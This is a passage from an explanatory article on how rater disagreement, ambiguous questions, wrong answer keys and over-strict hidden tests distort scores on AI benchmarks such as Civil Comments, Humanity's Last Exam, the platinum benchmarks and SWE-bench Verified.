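| Stronger model, asks which reading is meant | 0.95 | – | 0.760 |

The weaker model scores higher than the first one, although it makes more mistakes under any single reading. The two would tie if the weaker model's accuracy fell to about 0.91. The system that asks for clarification on every ambiguous item comes last by a wide margin because it gets no credit for a fifth of the test, even though many users would prefer a question to a guess.

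The formula also shows when ambiguity leaves rankings unchanged. Taking the more common reading more often raises a model's score in proportion to *ka*(2*p* − 1), which is zero when *p* is 0.5. If the key used either reading at random, all models that answer would lose the same 10% of their scores, and their order would stay the same. The reversal happens because the key uses the more common reading more often than the other. A larger panel strengthens this effect because it identifies the majority reading more reliably. With 101 raters, *p* rises from about 0.7 to about 0.98. The weaker model then scores 0.916 while the stronger one still scores 0.855, so the weaker model's lead grows from one point to six even though it answers less accurately.

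A fifth is a moderate assumption for *a*. Min and colleagues' workers found several answers for more than half of the search queries they examined, and Lee and colleagues, using a stricter criterion, still classed about a quarter of their sample as ambiguous. If half the items were ambiguous, the two models would score 0.713 and 0.782.

Independence is the weakest assumption. A model trained on labels from the same raters can learn how they read each kind of item. It will then match the key more often than the formula predicts, and at best will lose nothing to ambiguity, while an equally good model without that training will lose the full amount. Ambiguous items may also be harder than others on either reading. And with yes-or-no items, a model that takes the wrong reading and then makes a mistake matches the key by luck. This raises the first two scores in the table slightly, to 0.860 and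 0.870, but leaves their order unchanged.

### Accepting any reasonable reading

If both readings are reasonable, one could count both answers as correct. Guerdan and colleagues define a model's true performance as the share of its responses that are right under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. In their example, raters have to judge whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War, so either response would count as correct.

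One experiment used artificial data in which some items had more than one correct response, and scored a model against both a single gold label and the full set of correct responses. Scoring against the single label underestimated the model's performance, and the gap widened as the share of such items grew. The experiment illustrates the logic but does not measure any real benchmark, because the result follows almost directly from the definition. Using the full set normally can't lower the score, since it includes the gold label.

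Finding every reasonable response to every item is expensive, so Guerdan and colleagues propose estimating a range for the true score. In the example above, the stronger model scored 0.855, so 14.5% of its answers didn't match the key. If the team knows only that a fifth of the items are ambiguous, all of those mismatches might be on ambiguous items, and the true score could be anywhere from 0.855 to 1. If the team knows which items are ambiguous, it can see that 4 of the 14.5 points come from errors on clear items. Only the other 10.5 points are in doubt, so the range narrows to between 0.855 and 0.96. This range includes the model's accuracy on a fixed reading, 0.95.

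To find ambiguous items, Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting items by how much raters agree and choosing a cut-off. But raters can also disagree because of mistakes, and a team that treats careless labels as alternative readings will give models credit for wrong answers. Guerdan and colleagues' measure can also credit a response that is useless to the person who asked, because that person had only one reading in mind and the response may be right only under a different one.

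### Counting the people who would agree

Gordon and colleagues concluded the opposite, that scores on toxicity and misinformation are far too high. They ask what share of people would agree with the model's decision, so a verdict of "toxic" on "You people are unbelievable" would count as only partly right.

Simply counting votes would include people's slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to estimate each rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. They start with how often people contradict themselves. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability *f*, two answers to the same yes-or-no item differ when exactly one of them is a departure. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore

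*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

The data came from a version of the Civil Comments collection released by Google's Jigsaw unit, with 4 to 10 raters for each comment. It includes about 100,000 cases in which someone rated the same comment twice. Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly raters had split. For comments split about as evenly as the six-to-four example, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.176.

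The next step removes the estimated slips. The observed share of "toxic" votes, *s*, mixes people whose primary label is "toxic" and who gave it with people whose primary label is "not toxic" and who departed from it. Solving for the share of primary labels gives

(*s* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*) = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65

The method therefore turns a six-to-four vote into an estimated 65 to 35 split in settled opinion. If slips alone could explain the minority, the method assumes that everyone agrees. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels per comment from these estimated shares and scored models against all of them.

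They first tested an "oracle", an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer and so scores perfectly against the key.

| Task | Measure | Against the key | After the adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
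| Which sense a word has in a sentence | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A real toxicity model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it caught, fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while its precision, the share of its toxic predictions that were correct, fell only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.514.

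The real model looked close to perfect at ranking comments when judged by the key. After the adjustment, it was still close to the oracle, but both were far from perfect. Gordon and colleagues treat the oracle's score as the best any model could achieve. That is true for accuracy, but not strictly for ROC AUC, because the oracle answers only yes or no. A model that also ranked comments by how many people object to them could score higher.

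The size of the correction depends on the estimate of *f*. Many datasets contain no repeated ratings, and for those Gordon and colleagues infer *f* from patterns across raters. When they tried this on the toxicity data, the oracle's score was 0.806 instead of 0.734. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, which showed those people's usual answers. The adjustment moved the oracle's accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on those usual answers, and its ROC AUC only 36% of the way.

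Gordon and colleagues and Guerdan and colleagues disagree about the direction of the error because they are measuring different things. If both readings of the comment are reasonable, a model's verdict on it earns this much credit:

| Verdict | Majority key | Share of people who agree | Any reasonable reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Not toxic | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |

The middle column suits a company that wants to know how many users will object to its moderation. The last column suits a test of whether a model can follow an instruction that people interpret in different ways. Gordon and colleagues concede that their measure can be too harsh, since a rater who would say "toxic" might still accept "not toxic" as a fair decision.

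### Where the errors fall

A third approach keeps the majority label but makes mistakes on divided items count for less. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights each error by the absolute value of the logarithm of (yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1). An error on an item with a ten-to-zero vote counts about seven times as much as an error on one with a six-to-four vote. On the Civil Comments data, a simple model had an ordinary error rate of 5.3% and a weighted error rate of 1.8%. On photographs of turkeys that raters had checked for injuries, the rates were 6.7% and 4.2%.

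On the same collection of comments, Gordon and colleagues found models to be much worse than their scores, and Kang and Mussmann found them to be better. These results are compatible because models get most of the clear comments right, and for many of the rest, any answer would displease someone. But if the outvoted raters are the ones who recognised a slur, a mistake on that comment may do more harm than a mistake on a comment everybody understands, and a vote count doesn't show this. Kang and Mussmann also tried using the weights in training and found no consistent benefit.

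Bazaid and Zubiaga found the same concentration of errors in Arabic. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with the definition of sexism and a few examples, and two smaller models they had trained on part of the raters' labels. All three were wrong on 30–45% of the comments where raters had split, and on 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A rater picked at random disagrees with the majority on a third of the split comments, so the models did about as well there as another rater would have.

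Overall scores were similar as well. On Macro-F1, which weights sexist and non-sexist comments equally, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and the better of the smaller models 0.771. But between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments that it called sexist and the majority did not. It also labelled as sexist more than half of the comments that had only one "sexist" vote. The smaller models more often missed sexism, especially statements about women's proper role and generalisations buried in longer comments. If used for moderation, GPT-5.6 Terra would tend to remove too many comments and the smaller models too few.

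Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors seem to come from reading the criterion differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly called sexist, and 35 of them gave religious or modesty advice, such as that the hijab is an obligation. All three raters had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. The smaller models got them right after training on the same people's labels, an advantage that the formula does not account for because it assumes independence. The raters were more divided on 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist", as 14 of these had one vote for "sexist".

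The choice of raters also affected which model looked better. One Moroccan rater called about 35% of the test comments sexist, and the other two called 53–54% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the stricter two on 83–85% of comments and with the first on 73%, while the smaller models agreed about equally with each of the three. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because every rater in the study got at least 95% of the hidden check items right. But those items were clear cases, and the raters seem to have differed over where sexism begins.

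### Whether rankings survive a change of raters

If scores depend on the raters, rankings might too. Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to make rankings steadier. It estimates raters' error rates much as Dawid and Skene do, but it uses the resulting probabilities as scores instead of picking the most probable label for each item. A response with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7 of a point, with an intermediate amount for partly correct responses, so one changed vote no longer swings an item from no credit to full credit.

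Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. The data covered six models and 65 raters, with about seven judgements per response, and the raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. The researchers repeatedly left out some of the raters and ranked the models again. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 places with majority vote, 0.223 with Dawid and Skene's procedure and 0.197 with STABLEVAL.

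This is an improvement, but majority vote was already fairly stable. With all the raters included, the three methods ranked the six models in the same order, even though some scores changed considerably. Vicuna-13B's, for example, went from 0.478 to 0.622. The top two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were only 0.01 apart under majority vote, so small changes in the panel could easily have swapped them. On two datasets where raters agreed more, the ranking never changed under any method. On a very small dataset, with 78 judgements from two raters, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the others (0.587 against 0.503).

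Steadier rankings are useful when the instability comes from unreliable raters. They don't correct for an interpretation that most raters share, because STABLEVAL also assumes one hidden level of correctness per item. With raters A to E, the estimated probability that a disputed comment was toxic was already 100%, so awarding credit by probability would change nothing. The large panel in the accuracy example would produce a very stable ranking that put the weaker model first. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a stable ranking need not be fair and that models like STABLEVAL can hide minority views.

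### When a single label is reasonable

There are still good reasons to keep one answer per item. A platform has to leave a comment up or take it down, and YouTube has to decide whether a video can earn money. Gordon and colleagues make this point against scoring methods that only test whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion, since a model could do that perfectly and people would still object to the resulting decisions. Their oracle supports using the majority label because, if every objection counts equally, the majority's answer draws the fewest.

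Raters also make mistakes, and merging answers removes many of them. In the toxicity data, people departed from their usual label an estimated 12% of the time. When Gordon and colleagues scored the oracle for news credibility against every raw vote, its accuracy was 49.1%. It rose to 62.6% after they removed the estimated mistakes. A team that keeps all the votes and treats each as a considered opinion will therefore overstate how much people disagree.

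The case for a single key is strongest when an organisation has written down what it wants. If a site's policy says that moderators must judge a comment by its most natural reading in the thread, a model that uses a different reading has broken the policy, and its answer should be marked wrong. Röttger and colleagues therefore ask dataset creators to decide, before collecting any labels, whether they want annotators to give their own views or apply one rule. A vote among five people who had only a short definition also gives an organisation a label, but nobody has decided that its software should follow their reading.

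## Exam questions with more than one defensible answer

Giving each comment a single label causes problems because people disagree about what is toxic or sexist. Answer keys for arithmetic and chemistry exams have problems too, although these subjects seem less open to disagreement. Researchers who recheck such exams keep finding answers that are wrong, and others that are right only on one reading of the question.

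SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, includes a question whose listed answer is wrong under any interpretation. Someone has 14 bags of cookies, with the same number in each bag, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the answer key lists 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag.

Questions with more than one defensible answer are harder to fix. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. One asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. That is correct if every element in the last column of the periodic table counts as a noble gas. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents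 for searching scientific literature, objected that oganesson is probably a solid and perhaps too reactive to count as noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Changing 2 to 14 fixes the cookie question, but changing oganesson to radon would only switch the key from one reading to another.

### Platinum benchmarks

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and many people put the remaining errors down to bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was true. They made cleaned versions of fifteen older benchmarks, which they call "platinum" because a perfect score should be possible. Their procedure runs as follows:

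1. Several leading models answer every question.
2. People inspect each question on which at least one model's answer differs from the key.
3. If the question is sound but the key is wrong, they correct the key.
4. If the question is ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise broken, they delete it.

The researchers took random samples from the larger benchmarks. The table gives the results for eight of the fifteen.

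| Benchmark | Task | Questions checked | Deleted | Key corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | School maths | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| TabFact | Checking claims against a table | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a passage | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several passages | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage, often with sums | 250 | 41 | 6 |
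| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| VQA v2.0 | Questions about photographs | 600 | 352 | (all relabelled) |

Among the 3,062 questions without photographs, the team deleted 310 and corrected the answer keys for only 26. The questions were therefore faulty far more often than the answers, though not always because they could be read in two ways. One deleted GSM8K problem mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. A maths question about a curve omits its equations. Another question asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't show this.

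Most deletions from the reading benchmarks were made because the questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. Lee and colleagues would call much of this "variety" rather than ambiguity. For example, "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct answers to where the Colosseum is. The number of questions deleted from HotpotQA, 86, is therefore a poor estimate of how many were ambiguous.

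The cleaning uncovered real mistakes by the models. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that the pen got full of ink. Grammar allows that reading, but a pen full of ink is no reason for regret, and the team kept the question with "the coffee" as its answer. But for most of the benchmarks, bad questions and answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

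Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can miss ambiguous questions. If every model reads an ambiguous question the way the key does, nobody inspects it. Suppose five models answer, and each independently takes the key's reading with a probability of 70%. All five will then take that reading 17% of the time. If the probability is 95%, as it might be for a reading that most people find natural, they will all take it 77% of the time. Real models are not independent, because they learn from similar text, so the procedure would miss even more. The ambiguous questions that remain are thus mostly those where models share one reading, and a later model that takes the other will lose points on a test that is supposed to be free of ambiguity.

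### Which models miss the question

The platinum procedure treats a miss by a weak model and a miss by a strong one alike. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, make use of the difference. Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

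P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, with 0 for an average model. The other four numbers belong to the question:

- *b* is its difficulty.
- *a* is how sharply the probability changes as ability passes that difficulty.
- *c* is the probability for very weak models, which on a question with four options should be about 0.25.
- *d* is the ceiling, the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

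Take a four-option question of average difficulty, with *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.25. The ceiling changes the results like this:

| Model's ability | Sound key (*d* = 1) | Wrong key (*d* = 0) | Strong models split between two readings (*d* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 99% | under 1% | 50% |

Weak models guess, so they match a wrong key about a quarter of the time. Strong models work out the right answer, so they hardly ever match the wrong key. If a question is merely hard, the probability of matching the key stays low for most models but rises among the best, and the fit can capture this by raising *b* and leaving *d* near 1. But if the question is too hard even for the best models, the ceiling *d* will also look low.

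Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain multiple-choice questions in maths and science. The other four test LLM judges and reward models, so each item is a request with two or more responses, and the key records which is best. Estimating *d* directly was unstable, so they fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the curve with the ceiling at 0 fitted. That curve fitted better for 874 items.

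Among the top 200 items in this ranking, 95% had a wrong key, a figure that leaves out items Land and Bikel classed as subjective. In one item with a wrong key, the request is about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected response covers formal titles, hierarchy and punctuality.

But the 95% is less independent than it sounds, because strong models were used both to flag the keys and to check them. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If the best models all misread a question in the same way, the method would flag a sound key and the check might well confirm the error. This could happen with the question about the pen and the coffee, at least with models like those of early 2025. A much simpler ranking, by how often the ten strongest models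 disagree with the key, got 91.5% of its top 200 right by the same standard.

The method also leaves many bad items unflagged. By GPT-5.4's labels, 81% of the 874 flagged items, or about 700, were wrong or subjective. Only 3% of the rest were, but there are more than 18,000 of those, so that is still about 550 items. Land and Bikel had also set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. They looked separately at the few where that answer contradicted the key. Where it matched the key, an ambiguous item would go unnoticed, as in the platinum procedure.

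Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that some had no single best answer. These items had duplicate options, depended on an unstated convention, or offered two responses of nearly equal quality. They tended to come lower in the ranking, as the last column of the table would suggest, because a ceiling of 0.5 is about as far from 0 as from 1. The ranking is therefore good at finding wrong keys but weaker at finding contestable ones. Land and Bikel would keep contestable items for training, where errors can average out over many examples, but not for testing. However, errors don't average out when most raters share the same reading, because the errors then point in the same direction.

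A model can also gain points by matching incorrect answer keys. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the keys that the audit considered wrong, compared with 38% for its peers, which accounts for part of its high score. It may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only after leading models had failed to answer it correctly. It asked for questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

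Selecting questions that models get wrong also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models match the key on 90% of the questions with a correct key but only 5% of those with a wrong one. Of every 10,000 submissions, the exam will accept 950 questions with a correct key and 475 with a wrong one, so a third of the accepted questions will have a wrong key. The same selection favors ambiguous questions whose key follows an unusual reading, because models that choose the usual reading will miss them. In the previous section's calculation, keys usually followed the more common reading, which helped models that chose it too. In an exam selected like this one, the keys to ambiguous questions may well favor the less common reading.

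FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that about 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert found that the one-hour limit in the US standard applies to vials, and that an ampoule should be used immediately. If they are right, the official answer is wrong under any reading of the question.

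Phan and colleagues then had experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%, compared with 15.4% for the whole exam. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the counting rule. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18% becomes 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. Neither group's figure separates wrong answer keys from contestable ones. An expert may dissent because the key is false or because the question has another reading, and published papers can contradict a key for the same two reasons.

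In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts decided whether it passed. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts separately proposed corrections to the faulty questions that looked repairable, and the team settled on final versions of 1,143. The team kept the remaining 689 and marked them as uncertain.

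Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The last two columns below cover questions whose wording or answer changed. All results are for questions without images.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
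| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the team changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions. These five models kept the same order on the whole exam, but on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

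After revision, all five models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The selection effect would explain this if many of the changed questions were fairly ordinary ones that got into the exam because their answer keys were wrong. But the reviewers could also see the models' answers while making corrections, and may have leaned towards them.

When Zhai and colleagues repaired a faulty answer, it was usually incorrect rather than ambiguous. Incorrect answers ranged from about 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. This does not mean that contestable readings were rare, since the team sent to the uncertain set any question whose ambiguity it could not resolve, which left mostly clear errors among the repaired questions.

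One of the repairs is doubtful. Language models can produce text faster if a draft model proposes each next word and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the target and the draft give that word. The question was what share of proposals the target accepts when, as a sanity check, the same model is used as both draft and target. The original key was "less than 1", because the hardware uses different routines for drafting and checking, and rounding makes *p* and *q* differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues classed this answer as an error and changed it to exactly 1, on the grounds that *p* and *q* are equal in theory. Yet an engineer who ran the check would presumably see a number just below 1. The question could be about either the algorithm or the machine, so both answers are defensible, but each version of the key accepts only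 one.

Scores on the original exam rose quickly after it came out. Phan and colleagues reported about 8% for OpenAI's o1, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% by the time of HLE-Verified. But errors in the answer key limit how high a score can go. A model that got every unchanged question right and matched the original key on 20% of the changed ones, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, would score about 79%. This estimate assumes that HLE-Verified's corrections are sound and that the questions with images are no worse. A model that can search the web might also find the published answers and match even the wrong ones.

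The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the firm tests models, lists the original exam as a legacy test. The firm now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Models take it without tools, and a language model checks their answers against the key.

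### What deleting ambiguous questions costs

Vendrow and colleagues had a good reason to delete ambiguous questions. They wanted every remaining error to be the model's fault, and a question with two right answers can cause a model to be marked wrong for a defensible answer. Correcting a wrong answer key only takes work, but deleting an ambiguous question also removes the chance to see how a model handles it. People often ask such questions, as Min and colleagues found with search queries.

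SQuAD2.0 is an awkward case because its makers deliberately included questions that the passage does not answer, to test whether a model would decline to guess. Some question writers took a shortcut by changing "is" to "isn't" in existing questions. One result was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which the platinum version omits as nonsense. The question is worthless as a test of reading, but it would be useful to know whether a model points out that it makes no sense or replies with a number.

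Dropping every doubtful question would also change what an exam covers, leaving a larger share of mathematics and less of the subjects where experts depend on unstated conventions. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass at once, they judged more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine to be valid. The figure was 30% in physics and lower in engineering and the humanities. They could not decide whether most of the remaining statements were valid, often because a question rested on an unstated assumption or convention.

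Zhai and colleagues instead published the 689 uncertain questions with notes on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. This does not yet provide a way to score them, since the original key may be wrong or reflect only one reading, but it preserves material for testing how models handle ambiguity. On an exam cleaned of all ambiguous questions, a model that would notice a second reading and ask about it can get the same score as one that always picks a reading and answers with complete confidence.

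## Coding tasks whose hidden tests enforce one reading of the request

Coding benchmarks usually run a model's program through a set of tests instead of comparing it with a stored answer, because very different programs can all be correct. Somebody still has to decide what the tests check, so one person's interpretation of the request can shape the tests just as it can shape an answer key.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group already passes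 on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The first group of tests comes from the developer who fixed the issue. Developers usually write such tests to confirm that their own fix works, and have no reason to make them work with other fixes. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress.

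### What the audits found

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

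- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the description leaves open.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description doesn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. It is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to be faulty.

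One of the 138 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show that a variable was a string. The developer who added this wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports it by name. If a patch makes the diagrams correct but has no function with that name, the import fails before the tests can check any diagram.

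Another example comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as with *a* = 17 × 17 and *p* = 17. The developer's patch fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. But the task description mentions only the missing solution, and OpenAI's models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

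In one case, the developer seems to have read a request differently from the person who made it. A user asked pylint to stop keeping data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The hidden test accepts only the cache directory, so the developer presumably regarded the files as temporary. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that none of the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed this test. When they loosened it to accept other sensible locations, all 30 passed.

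Aggarwal and Hu searched all of SWE-bench Verified for tasks with overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, prompted them to judge whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass, and flagged the task only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks that earlier audits and results had sorted, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones, although both groups were clear cases. It flagged 23% of the full benchmark. On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

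Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests for those tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. Of these, 61% now passed. Looser tests also accept bad patches. The new pylint test, for instance, would accept a folder in `/tmp`, which nobody had asked for. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, with the two joint leaders falling to third and fourth. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound.

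Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed 31 failed patches to maintainers of three of the projects. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers were also deciding whether to accept each patch into their project, and they turn down many patches that solve the reported problem.

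### What a model gains by remembering the fix

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so the original fixes may be in a model's training data. This overlap, called contamination, can raise scores on any test, but it helps most on tasks with incomplete descriptions because the fix contains what the description leaves out.

OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One concerned Django, a framework for building websites. In the ticket behind the task, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham asked for a page where people could edit existing records but not add new ones. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The ticket contains the phrase "edit only" but doesn't propose a parameter. In a mailing-list post with the same title, Rav (2016) had suggested `can_create`, which would have worked equally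 well. GPT-5.2's written reasoning refers to an `edit_only` parameter that Django had perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2, which suggests that it remembered the release notes, although a model might also have guessed the name from the ticket.

Memorised fixes can help a model more on tasks whose tests require an unstated detail than on tasks with complete descriptions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks with complete descriptions and 100 that require an unstated detail. A model solves 85% of the first group and guesses the detail in 10% of the second, so it solves 350 tasks. If it had also memorised the fixes for 40% of each group, it would solve 24 more tasks in the first group and 36 more in the second. The second group makes up a fifth of the benchmark but would account for three fifths of the gain. A model that had memorised nothing could therefore score lower than a weaker model that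 had memorised some fixes.

Memorisation of SWE-bench Verified is widespread. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, and human experts looked for details that the model supplied before seeing them. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. They then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming things, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did, which lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes didn't lower scores on tasks more recent than the models, so they probably hadn't just made the work harder.

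It is still unknown how much of this benefit occurs on tasks with incomplete descriptions. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent can pass a flagged task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the code or recalling it. They leave distinguishing between these to future work.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its task descriptions list requirements and the names that new functions should have, which ought to prevent cases like `get_annotation`. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

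OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date as 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so both counts could be too low.

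Some tests are too strict, and some prompts omit a requirement or are misleading, so a reasonable solution can fail. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

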